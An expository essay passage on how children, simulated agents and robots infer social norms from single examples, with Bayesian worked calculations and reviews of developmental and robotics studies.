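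The infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character that had acted like the pair, or welcomed one that hadn't. Widening pupils are a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the pair to approve of conformity. The effect was fairly clear among the 29 infants in the analysis (p = 0.019), but Köster and Hepach had to exclude 15 others because of poor eye-tracking data. Looking times for the final scene did not show the predicted pattern. A control test with objects that moved by themselves found no effect, which suggests that mere consistency doesn't explain the result. But the control had only 19 infants and one trial of each kind, so it could easily have missed an effect.

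Even if the result holds up, it concerns what the infants thought the other characters would do. The expectation that a group will sanction an outsider by rejecting them is descriptive, and a person can hold it while thinking the group is being unfair. Köster and Hepach acknowledge this reading but favor the view that the infants implicitly understood norms. They also consider whether the infants simply thought that the characters liked others who acted as they did. Pupil measurements, like looking times, can't distinguish a violated norm from a failed prediction. The finding is still useful, since a child who expects people to disapprove of nonconformity has part of what she needs to learn that it is wrong.

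### Enforcement in different societies

Most of the puppet experiments tested children in Western cities. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. They taught some children to sort objects by colour and others to sort them by shape, then paired children who had learned different rules. The child who was watching therefore saw another child apparently break the rule, although that child was only following the rule she had learned. This design also avoids the problems with puppets and staged mistakes.

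Children in all eight societies intervened, but they varied in how much they did so and in the words, gestures and actions they used. The interventions seemed to work, since they predicted whether the other child would switch to the observer's rule. Rural children protested as much as urban children, or more. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the researchers had expected less direct protest in small rural communities, where everyone knows everyone and concern for reputation can discourage rule-breaking.

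Kanngiesser and colleagues describe the enforcement of conventional norms as an apparent human universal that emerges early. An inherited mechanism like Sripada and Stich's would easily explain this. But Heyes points out that people everywhere also face similar problems of cooperation and have similar general abilities for solving them, so different societies could arrive at the same behaviour independently. To show that a trait is innate, a researcher would have to show that it develops before children could have learned it, and children of five to eight have had years to watch people correct each other.

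Adults also teach children unintentionally, through their tone of voice and casual remarks about other people. Heyes cites a finding that Western children use words such as "must" and "should" more often if their parents do. This fits the variation in how children protest, but it doesn't show where the urge to protest comes from. The researchers told Medical Xpress that they next wanted to find out whether children learn how to intervene from adults or from older children.

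Recent work in the Republic of the Congo suggests that the answer may depend on the community. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers who live in the same villages. By middle childhood, children in both groups had learned the local norms for sharing within their own group and with the other one. But in interviews with 66 adults about how they had learned to share, the Bandongo mostly described instruction, while the BaYaka mostly described observation and imitation.

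BaYaka adults don't usually single out someone who has shared badly. They may blame selfishness for a failed hunt, condemn it in a public speech, or act it out in a satirical performance. BaYaka children can evidently learn a norm without often seeing anyone rebuke a particular offender. But Lew-Levy and colleagues studied sharing, which matters much more to people than how to sort blocks, and the adults may have misremembered how they learned it. The results show that children can learn norms in different ways, but don't settle whether an inherited mechanism helps them do so.

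### The unusual and the forbidden

Heyes's account is attractive as a robot design, though she doesn't propose it as one. The robot would record what usually happens in each setting, register an error when something else happened, and learn from people's reactions which interventions work. After seeing one cup put on the left-hand shelf, it could object when somebody put another on the right-hand shelf. In a protest experiment it might behave much like a three-year-old, although it wouldn't represent any rule.

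A robot that objected only to unusual behavior would make mistakes in an ordinary household. Suppose that a guest sings in the kitchen for the first time, which is allowed, and that the family's teenage son leaves wet towels on the bathroom floor every morning, even though his parents have asked him not to. The robot would object to the singing but not to the towels.

Feedback would help, because the robot could learn that the parents scold their son about the towels. Heyes's mechanism includes learning from feedback as well as from how often things happen. But a robot that has seen a cup put away once has no scolding to learn from. It would have to rely on how well the new event matches the old one, which doesn't show whether anyone would mind.

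A robot that kept separate records of what people do and what they require could record a regular practice before it knew whether the practice was required. For example, it could store "cups usually go on the left" as a fact about the household and leave open whether they have to. Surprise at an exception could still prompt the robot to look for a norm or ask someone, but would not be enough to make it object.

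## A Bayesian account of learning a norm from one example

A learner who has seen one act can't be certain that a norm lies behind it. How confident she should be depends partly on the act and partly on what she believed beforehand. Bayes' rule, which Buchsbaum and her co-authors applied to the sticker box, treats these as separate terms.

In words, the learner takes the probability she gave an idea beforehand, multiplies it by how strongly the idea predicted what she then saw, and divides by how probable that observation was overall. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

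P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

P(*h*) is the prior, P(*d* | *h*) is the likelihood, and the result, P(*h* | *d*), is the posterior. To get P(*d*), the learner multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each hypothesis she is considering and adds the products.

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses the rule to explain how children learn words from a few examples. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian "dog" faces much the same problem as the newcomer who sees one cup go into a cupboard, because the word could mean this animal, all Dalmatians, all dogs or all animals.

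Perfors (2014) describes the Bayesian learner as a standard of comparison, so the account does not require a three-year-old to calculate probabilities. When children depart from that standard, the reason may be limited memory or priors that differ from the ones the modeller assumed.

### One deliberate act

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an adult could do ten things with a snail shell and a piece of wood, one of which is to push the shell forward. Without a norm, the adult is equally likely to do any of the ten, so the probability of a push is 0.1. If a norm requires pushing, the adult pushes with probability 0.9, and the other nine acts share the remaining 0.1, or about 0.011 each. Before seeing the adult act, the child thinks there is a 0.2 chance that such a norm exists.

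She then sees the adult push the shell on purpose:

P(norm | push) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The same result is easier to follow in odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The push is nine times as likely with the norm as without it, so the odds become 9 to 4. If the child had started at 0.02, her odds would have been 1 to 49, and the same factor of nine would have raised them to 9 to 49, a probability of about 0.16. Two children who reason equally well could therefore see the same act and disagree about whether there is probably a norm.

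If the wood had slipped and pushed the shell by accident, the push would have been equally likely with or without a norm. The child's probability that a norm exists would have stayed at 0.2, which fits the lack of protest after "Oops!".

This example makes the task too easy for the child, because she considers only one possible norm. Before the adult moved, any of the ten acts might have been the required one. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance of some norm about the shell and divides it equally, giving 0.02 to each act. Because she doesn't know which act a norm would require, she considers an adult who follows a norm exactly as likely to push the shell as an adult who follows none. Seeing the push therefore leaves the probability that there is any norm at 0.2, but it raises the probability of a norm that requires pushing from 0.02 to 0.18, so she learns which norm is most likely if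 there is one.

To learn more than that, she has to see something people would rarely do without a norm. Hardly anyone would benefit from or enjoy pushing a broken shell a short way with a stick. Suppose an adult would do it without a norm one time in a hundred instead of one in ten. With the prior still divided equally among the ten acts, seeing the push raises her probability for a norm requiring it from 0.02 to about 0.69.

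On this calculation, the act is good evidence of a norm because it is pointless. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding of the child studies, but it fits the contrast between the snail shell in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* and the red berries, which personal taste was enough to explain. An older observer might think of other explanations for the push, such as boredom or a psychology experiment, and each would make the norm less probable.

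### When the puppet does otherwise

In the simpler example, the adult's act raised the child's probability that the norm exists to 0.69. A puppet now picks up the shell and deliberately does something else with it. This particular act would have a probability of about 0.011 if the norm existed and the puppet followed it as reliably as the adult, and 0.1 if there were no norm. The puppet's act is thus one-ninth as likely with the norm as without it, which cancels the effect of the adult's act and returns the child's probability to exactly 0.2.

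| Probability of the norm at the start | After the adult's act | After the puppet's act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.6 |

Three-year-olds protest at this point, saying that it doesn't go like this. An ideal learner who started with a prior of 0.2 would instead be giving up the norm. If the children are reasoning sensibly, they must be assuming something that the example leaves out.

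The children might have a higher prior. A child who starts at 0.6 is still at 0.6 after seeing both acts, so she has some reason to object. But then the two acts have made no difference overall, and she must have thought the norm more likely than not before anyone touched the shell. This is hard to believe of a child who watches adults do many unregulated things every day.

It seems more likely that she gives the puppet less weight than the adult. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the puppet knows the norm, and that if it doesn't, it picks one of the ten acts at random. Its act then lowers the probability she gives the norm only from 0.69 to 0.56. She can still think the norm probably exists as long as she puts the chance that the puppet knows it below five in eight. If she is sure the puppet doesn't know the norm, its act doesn't change her estimate.

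The experiments give children good reason to think this way, because Max is asleep or out of the room during the demonstration and gets simple tasks wrong in the warm-up. Xu and Tenenbaum also allow learners to discount an odd example as an outlier. But a puppet who can't be expected to know a norm can hardly be blamed for breaking it. If this explanation is right, the children's protests are more like correcting a beginner than accusing a wrongdoer.

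The same assumption can reproduce the timing of protest in Butler and colleagues' experiment with five puppets, where a lesson increased normative protest against the second puppet but not against the first or the later ones. The model gives each puppet an even chance of knowing the norm, and children protest whenever the norm is more likely than not to exist. A child who overheard the adult starts with a probability of 0.69 that the norm exists, which falls to 0.56 after the first puppet and 0.41 after the second. If a lesson doubles the odds, the child who received it starts at 0.82 and falls to 0.71, 0.58 and then 0.44. Both children protest against the first puppet, only the child who had the lesson protests against the second, and neither protests against the third. These numbers were chosen to fit the results, so they show only that a Bayesian learner could behave like this. A more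 careful learner would also consider whether five puppets who all do the same thing have a norm of their own.

Children may also expect people to break norms fairly often. The exact return to 0.2 depends on assuming that people comply 90% of the time. If they comply only half the time, the adult's push and the puppet's deviation are both weaker evidence. The push then raises the child's probability from 0.2 to 0.56, and the deviation lowers it only to 0.41. A child might also protest when her probability is well below one half, if a mistaken objection would do her little harm.

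### How far the norm reaches

The account so far assumes that a norm applies to everyone. A child who also considers norms that apply only to some people can explain the puppet's act in another way. Suppose she divides her 0.2 into 0.16 for a norm that binds everyone and 0.04 for one that binds the adult's group but not the puppet. After she sees both acts, the probabilities are 0.12 for the universal norm, 0.27 for the group norm, and 0.61 for no norm. The group norm was a quarter as likely as the universal one and is now more than twice as likely. The child now has more reason to believe there is a norm, since the total probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.39, but she has little reason to correct the puppet because, if there is a norm, it probably doesn't bind the puppet.

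People do seem to use disagreement in this way. *Rational learners and metaethics* (Ayars and Nichols) reports experiments in which people took consensus as evidence about whether a claim was universally true. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives the example of an Australian child who knows July as a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. She doesn't have to conclude that anyone is mistaken, because each statement can be true of a different hemisphere.

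A learner can also get evidence about scope when nobody disagrees. In another of May's examples, a friend on the telephone has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random, and rolls it twelve times. Every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided die to have produced them.

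Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. If the examples are a random sample of the things a hypothesis covers, then the probability of any particular set of *n* examples is:

P(*d* | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ

Here the size of *h* is the number of things it covers. With every example, a narrower hypothesis that still fits becomes more probable relative to a wider one. In Xu and Tenenbaum's example, a learner who sees one Dalmatian called a "fep" could easily take the word to mean either "Dalmatian" or "dog". After four Dalmatians, "dog" still fits, but "Dalmatian" looks much more likely because it would be a strange coincidence if four random dogs were all Dalmatians.

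The principle depends on random sampling, as Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge. If no guests have been in the kitchen, a newcomer who sees four members of a family put their cups on the left-hand shelf should not conclude that guests are exempt. She would have seen only family members even if the norm applied to guests too.

The principle also creates a difficulty for one-shot learning. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gives every logically possible set of things the same prior, the best hypothesis is always the one that covers only the examples, so she never generalises. In a community of ten people, a randomly chosen example of a norm-follower is ten times as likely if the norm binds only that person as it is if the norm binds all ten. To conclude that the norm probably binds everyone, she must have considered this more than ten times as likely beforehand as the norm binding only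 that person. Children who correct a puppet after watching one adult must therefore either have a strong prior in favour of wide norms or not treat the adult as a random sample.

### Do people assume that norms are wide?

Partington and colleagues compared people with a Bayesian learner that has no such preference. In their island experiments, four ribbon-wearers from one group broke a rule, and participants judged whether the rule also applied to the other group. The model has only two hypotheses, that the rule binds the offenders' group or that it binds the whole island, and gives them equal prior probability. If the offenders' group makes up a fifth of the island, four offenders in a row from that group are 625 (5⁴) times as likely under the narrow rule as under the island-wide one. If it makes up four-fifths, they are only about 2.4 times as likely.

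The table shows how often the model and the children extended the rule to the other group. The children were five to eight years old.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Partington and colleagues conclude from the gap between people and the model that people have a prior in favour of inclusive rules, but a prior alone does not explain the adults' answers very well. A prior is what the learner believes before seeing the offenders, so it should not depend on which group they come from. Yet to bring the model's figure to the adults' 28%, the prior would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1, compared with about 10 to 1 in the 50% version and about 2 to 1 in the 80% version.

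The adults' answers in these three versions fit better with another explanation, that they had no preference for inclusive rules but treated the four offenders as much weaker evidence than four random draws. If the four offenders together counted as about 0.6 of a single draw, the adults would extend the rule in 28%, 40% and 47% of cases, very close to what they did. This calculation can't settle the matter because it uses the published averages, which show how many people gave an answer, not how confident each person was. But discounting the evidence would be reasonable, since somebody had made a video and chosen whom to highlight.

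A learner with no bias towards wide norms would extend the rule at most half the time, however little weight she gave the evidence. Five- and six-year-olds extended it in 66% of cases when the offenders came from the 20% group, compared with 38% for seven- and eight-year-olds. Adults extended it in 70% of cases when the offenders' group filled the whole island. The bias is therefore better supported for young children, and for adults who have seen no second group living alongside the first, than for adults in general.

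The younger children may also have noticed more than their judgements suggest. When children of all ages put the rule into their own words, 45% of usable answers in the 20% version limited it to one group, compared with 31% in the 80% version. Partington and colleagues report that the younger children's answers also followed this pattern.

Participants also judged a purple, spiky visitor to the island called a Zorg. Adults applied the rule to the Zorg more often than to the island's other group (42% versus 28% in the 20% version). This makes sense because they had seen members of the other group wear ribbons without anyone objecting, but had seen nothing to suggest that Zorgs were exempt. Max is more like the Zorg than like the other group, because nobody has said that he belongs to a different group and the child has not seen him or anyone like him act differently without being corrected.

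All the participants knew that the island had rules and heard which acts broke them. The experiments therefore measure how people infer the scope of a norm they already know exists, whereas a child who watches the snail shell does not already know that there is a norm.

### Doing and allowing

A rule's scope also includes the kinds of conduct it forbids. A rule about litter might forbid only dropping it, or it might also forbid leaving other people's litter on the ground. Psychologists call the narrower version act-based, because it forbids causing an outcome but still lets people allow it. Everything that breaks the narrower rule also breaks the wider one, so the size principle applies. If every observed violation involves someone dropping litter, the narrower rule becomes more likely with each example.

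*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people learn the distinction between causing an outcome and failing to prevent it by Bayesian inference from examples. It argues against the views that people are born with a moral grammar or that emotions produce the distinction. In the experiments, as the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes them, participants saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. They counted a failure to prevent an outcome as a violation only when the examples had included omissions.

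A single violation was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. The size principle is weakest after one example, so it is unlikely to explain this by itself. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people already expect rules to be act-based because most of the rules they have learned are. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, meaning a general belief about rules that a learner forms from particular ones. Similarly, someone who opens five kitchen drawers and finds only one kind of thing in each may come to expect this of drawers in general. If she then sees a single fork in a sixth drawer, she can guess that the drawer is full of forks, even if none of the first five held forks.

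To test this, Ayars and Nichols varied what participants learned beforehand. Some first learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, and others learned three that prohibited only producing it. When they then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think it prohibited allowing the outcome, too. Three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In a final study, participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

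These results show that a few examples can shift people's expectations about new rules, but not where the original expectation came from. The experiments make it plausible that the expectation was learned, but an innate bias that experience can adjust would produce the same results.

In the blog post, May objects to this as a way of learning morality, arguing that a person who understands a rule's purpose can see that it ought to cover some cases nobody has mentioned, just as legislators can close a loophole. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unwashed dishes and unanswered emails, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Neither point seriously weakens the account as a theory of arbitrary norms. A child can't, for example, work out from the purpose of daxing whether the block may go in sideways.

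### Agents that look for shared rules

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents software agents that learn norms in roughly this way. The agents earn rewards by eating apples in a simple simulated world. Apples grow back more slowly if the agents strip an orchard or let the river get dirty. Each agent has a territory and a role, such as farmer or cleaner.

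A learning agent joins three experienced agents who follow up to five norms, including a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. The learner starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a low prior. At every step, it works out how likely the others' actions would be if they were pursuing their own rewards under each candidate norm, and updates its beliefs. An agent that walks around a patch of apples gives up a reward, and a norm against taking them would explain why. The same reasoning applies to the pointless push, which was informative because the adult had nothing to gain from it.

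The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare this speed and flexibility to norm learning in children and adults. But 300 steps of three other agents' behaviour is much more evidence than one push. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned when its probability reached 0.95. A learner that starts at 0.05 needs its odds to grow by a factor of 361 to reach that threshold. This would take three conforming acts if each multiplied the odds by nine, as in the snail shell example.

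The agents also learned many norms that nobody was following. With all five norms in force, the learner had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had acquired were real. With just one norm in force, only 6% were real. The share of acquired norms that were real fell as the learner watched for longer. With five norms in force, it had been 47% a quarter of the way through, although the learner had found only a quarter of the five by then.

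Some of these errors were harmless because many of the candidate rules overlapped. An agent that learned to act when the river is 30% dirty may also have learned a separate rule about 40%. In a full Bayesian calculation, a rule that explained the behavior well would have made its rivals less likely, but the agents scored each rule separately. Other errors were more serious. The learner concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, only because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. A child who has never seen her parents paint the ceiling green could similarly conclude that painting it green is forbidden.

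The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to catch up with the cleaners first and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4. It had assumed that the others knew all the norms and were complying, so it took failure as a sign that there was no duty. A three-year-old who sees Max fumble in the warm-up doesn't seem to make this mistake.

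In another experiment, three agents started as learners with no established norms. Each tried out norms it thought might exist, the others saw it comply, and they eventually agreed on a shared set. Many of these norms had no useful function. Learners who all expect norms can therefore turn a spurious norm into a real one, because they all come to hold it. Five-year-olds who invent a way to use a toy and then enforce it may be doing something similar.

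### The priors that one-shot learning needs

A learner who gets from one act to a norm has to make at least five assumptions. They enter the calculation in different places.

| Assumption | What it determines |
|---|---|
| How common norms are | The prior probability that some norm covers the situation |
| Which acts count as evidence | How much likelier an act is with a norm than without one |
| Default scope | How the prior divides between wide and narrow norms |
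| Form | What the norm implies about acts the learner has not seen |
| Reliability of the model | The chance that this person knows the norm and follows it |

Each of these could be innate or learned. In a hierarchical model, the learner forms overhypotheses about what norms are usually like while learning particular norms, and then uses these overhypotheses as priors for the next norm.

Three-year-olds seem to expect norms to be fairly common, since they infer norms that no adult has indicated. How high a child's prior probability for a norm must be to infer one from a single demonstration depends on the act. If people do ten acts equally often, and any of the ten might be the required one, then the probability that the demonstrated act is required cannot exceed 0.9 times the prior probability that some norm exists. The child would need a prior of about 0.56 to think the act more likely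 required than not. For an act as pointless as pushing the shell, a prior of 0.2 is enough.

A child could learn this prior by keeping count. Suppose she begins as if she had already met five situations, one of which had a norm, so her prior is 0.2. If she then learns that six of ten more situations have norms, her prior for the next one is (1 + 6) / (5 + 10), or about 0.47. If none of the ten had a norm, it would be about 0.07. But she has to find out which acts were required. If she counts her own guesses as confirmed cases, each spurious norm she infers will raise her prior and make her more likely to infer another.

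The method of Ayars and Nichols would be a good way to test whether the prior comes from experience. Before the snail shell demonstration, some children could see several odd acts that other adults then do differently without anyone minding, which would show that the acts are free choices. If it does, these children should protest less against the puppet than the other children.

Paulus and Schmidt's *The early development of the normative mind* gives an agent's intentionality as an example of the minimal evidence from which three-year-olds infer rules. In the 2011 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, an act that looked familiar to the adult led to more protest from children than an improvised one. In the calculation, a deliberate and practised act would have a high likelihood ratio, an improvised act a lower one, and an accident a ratio of one.

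Children may not need to learn separately that an accident is poor evidence of a norm. An accident is also poor evidence of what a person wants or what a tool is for, so a general understanding of other people's actions could be enough. The study with laws that punish accidents shows that adults can revise their views about whether an accident can break a rule. This is a different question from whether an accident can reveal a rule, though experience might well affect people's views on both.

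Children's behavior is consistent with a default assumption that a norm applies to everyone until something limits it to a group. Three-year-olds correct a puppet who was not there for the demonstration, and five- and six-year-olds extend a rule to a group in which they have seen no one break it. But when the experimenter had said how "we" do it, three-year-olds mostly let an outsider, Henri, play as he liked.

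Partington and colleagues suggest that this default could be an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. They also consider that people may have no such prior expectation, but give the inclusive hypothesis extra weight whenever it fits the evidence. The youngest children were the most inclusive, which counts slightly against the view that experience teaches children to expect broad norms. But most of the rules a five-year-old knows may come from a home or classroom where they apply to every child present. If children do learn the default from experience, those who grow up where neighbouring groups visibly follow different customs should have a narrower one.

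The act a child sees might be required or merely permitted, or the norm behind it might prohibit something else. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) examines what people infer about acts that a set of rules doesn't mention. Participants heard about a farm with several barns and two rules for its mice. The rules permitted, forbade or required the mice to enter the red and yellow barns. Participants then judged whether a mouse was allowed to enter the green barn.

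When the rules were permissions, adults concluded that the green barn was off limits, rating it 1.9 on average on a six-point scale of permissibility. When the rules were prohibitions, they concluded that it was allowed, with an average rating of 5.7. Children aged four to six leaned the same way, although the result for permissions was marginal. When the rules were obligations, adults did not think the green barn was forbidden once the mouse had met its obligation, but 23 of 33 children said it was not okay to go in.

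If three-year-olds reason similarly, a child might protest against Max whether she took the adult's act to be required or only permitted, because either way she would think other acts were not allowed. The protest experiments then couldn't show which she had inferred. Extending the barn findings to these experiments is a stretch, though, because an older mouse taught the barn rules and the rule book contained no others. A teacher who says that two barns are allowed implies that the others are not, but an adult who silently pushes a shell doesn't imply that other acts are forbidden.

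Learners could acquire these expectations from the way people teach. Nichols (*Rational rules*, 2021) offers a statistical account of how people come to believe that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Observation without teaching may make some forms of norm easier to learn than others. In the simulated orchard, new agents picked up a prohibition on over-harvesting from their elders even with lifespans of only 50 steps, but duties did not reliably survive with lifespans of 600. Everyone obeys a prohibition all the time, whereas a cleaner's duty can be observed only when a cleaner is at work and the river is dirty.

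Children must give the adult more weight than the puppet, Max, or his act would cancel the demonstration. Some evidence suggests that children do weigh people differently. They prefer to learn a game from a person who has been reliable, and four- and five-year-olds sometimes follow a persistent dissenter over a majority. The experiment with the reliable and unreliable players also suggests that children can adjust these weights within a single session. Over a longer period, a child could learn that adults are more likely than puppets to know how things are done.

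Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents the simplest version of this assumption, that everyone knows the norms. The learner then doesn't have to infer what each of the others believes, but it can't tell a farmer who has no duty to pay from one who can't catch the cleaner. They suggest that better learners should distinguish an unintentional failure to comply from the absence of a norm. A learner that also tracked each agent's competence could discount a clumsy farmer's failures, much as a three-year-old seems to discount Max's.

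## Robots and language-model agents that learn norms from few examples

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their orchard agents a list of candidate norms. A robot in a home kitchen has no such list, so it needs a way to represent norms before it can infer one.

### What a robot has to store

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or avoid an action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it.

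On this definition, a robot has to store an action, a context, and whether the action is required, forbidden or permitted. It also has to estimate the norm's prevalence, which is the share of people who comply, and how strongly people demand compliance. Malle and colleagues put demand on a scale where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. A robot that has seen one cup go on the left-hand shelf could store a value slightly above 0.5 and revise that value later. Graded values also help when norms conflict, because the robot can break the weaker one.

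One proposal is to store a norm's prevalence as a confidence interval around the demand value. A robot with little experience could have trouble interpreting a wide interval, which might mean either that many people ignore the norm or that the robot has observed very few people so far.

Norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to just one scene. This figure probably overstates how context-specific norms are, since few people shown a picture of a jogging path would mention general norms such as not stealing.

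A robot could infer norms from what people say, what they do, the drawbacks and effects of their actions, and how others react, but each source is incomplete. People rarely state norms aloud. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing observable. Disapproval is very informative, but it is least common where nearly everyone complies. The drawbacks of an action can help, because everyone in the ice-cream line would rather be served at once, and a norm explains why they wait. The pointless push of the snail shell was informative for a similar reason.

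Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone won't produce a robot that understands norms. They recommend building in a starting set of norms and letting the robot add to it by watching, listening and asking for advice. They also say that children readily infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three, citing the first daxing study. But the adult in that study named the game and said which move was wrong, so the children were learning from something close to instruction. The later experiments with the overheard stranger and the snail shell support the claim much better.

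### Learning whose things not to touch

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system of this kind for norms about property and ran it on a Baxter robot. The robot stores each norm as a logical rule. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that it must not throw away anything that somebody owns. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids.

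The robot also keeps a list of rulings about particular objects and an estimate of who owns what. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule against throwing the wallet away has a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength is above a threshold the user has set.

Suppose the robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues point out that this remark contains a claim about who owns the mug, a ruling about this mug, and a general rule that explains the ruling. The robot handles rulings and rules differently.

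If a person forbids an action on one object and no existing rule covers the case, the robot looks for a new rule. It starts with one that forbids the action on everything, then adds conditions, such as "owned by someone" or "red", to exclude as many allowed objects as possible while still covering the forbidden one. If a person instead allows something that a rule forbids, the robot looks for a narrower rule that covers the allowed object, and makes whatever that rule covers an exception to the old one.

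When a person states a general rule, the robot can adopt it at once. It may narrow the rule to exclude objects it already knows are allowed, but it never widens it. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may expect the listener to infer "while I'm using it" from context, but almost never means "Don't touch anybody's stuff".

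The robot's one-shot learning therefore depends on someone stating the rule. As in the cup problem, a ruling about a single object leaves several rules possible. If the robot has been told only that it may not throw away Casey's red mug, then "throw nothing away", "throw away nothing red" and "throw away nothing of Casey's" all fit equally well. Its scoring method counts only how many allowed objects a rule would wrongly forbid, and with no examples of allowed objects, that number is zero for every candidate.

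In a simulation with 20 blocks and three hidden rules, a robot that knew who owned each block and received rulings on all of them formed rules that predicted 99.5% of the rulings correctly. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with rulings on half the blocks and to 78.7% with rulings on only five. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been 58.3% accurate. When the robot had few rulings, it often formed rules that meant something quite different from the real ones, even where they made the right predictions.

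Even in these examples, a person had to tell the robot what it could or couldn't do with each object instead of silently demonstrating it, and the robot learned only about its own actions. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to infer norms from how people treat each other's things, so Baxter never encountered a case like the snail shell.

If someone forbids Tan and colleagues' robot to throw away an object it has classified as unowned, the object may have an owner, or there may be a rule the robot hasn't learned. Ideally, the robot would weigh these explanations using a prior over rules. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose that prior, so they used a cut-off instead. The robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the rulings conflict with its predictions. Otherwise, it revises its estimate of who owns the object.

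### Asking about each place

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had a humanoid robot called Pepper learn by asking. They drove Pepper through ten locations on a university campus, including kitchens, classrooms and bathrooms. Pepper identified the type of place from video, and a person confirmed or corrected its answer. The robot then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do certain things there, such as walking or talking loudly. Ayub and Wagner limited the questions to three so that the robot wouldn't annoy people.

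The robot stored each answer as a Dempster-Shafer interval, which has two numbers instead of a single probability. The lower number is how far the evidence supports a statement, and the upper number is how far the evidence leaves it possible. An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, while [0.5, 0.5] means there is good evidence for even odds. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either, and the difference matters to a learner with only one example.

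Pepper's method doesn't take advantage of this. The first answer sets the interval to [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no, so the robot is completely certain after hearing one person once. Only a later answer about the same action can widen the interval. In the results, for instance, talking loudly was allowed in kitchens at [1, 1], while being quiet in libraries had [0.5, 1]. A cautious one-shot learner should instead start from [0, 1] and narrow the interval as evidence comes in.

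Ayub and Wagner also decided in advance how broadly each norm would apply. An answer given in one bathroom applies to every place that Pepper recognises as a bathroom and to nowhere else. That is a sensible guess for norms about noise, but it would be wrong for a household's rule that cups go on the left, which applies only in that home.

### What one detour reveals

A robot can also learn a prohibition without being told, by noticing what someone goes out of their way to avoid. In the method from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), the robot starts with a model of what a person could do and what she wants, such as a short route. It then looks for prohibitions that would make her actual behaviour less surprising.

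Their model gives each possible route ξ a probability that depends on its reward R(ξ), which here is minus the number of steps:

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Z is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all allowed routes. A prohibition removes routes, which makes Z smaller and every remaining route more probable. The best prohibition therefore removes as many attractive routes as possible without removing the one she took.

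Suppose a kitchen floor has nine tiles in three rows. A woman on the front-left tile steps back to the middle row, walks along it and comes forward to the front-right tile. This takes four steps, whereas crossing the front-middle tile would take two. If she can move one tile at a time in four directions and stops on arrival, there are 49 routes of up to six steps. The table shows how probable her route is under different prohibitions.

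| Forbidden tiles | Probability of her route |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Front-middle | 45% |
| Front-middle and back-middle | 60% |
| All four tiles she didn't step on | 71% |

The detour is good evidence that she was avoiding the front-middle tile. Forbidding the back row as well raises the probability further, although her route gives no particular reason to think anything is wrong there, because she had no need to go that far back.

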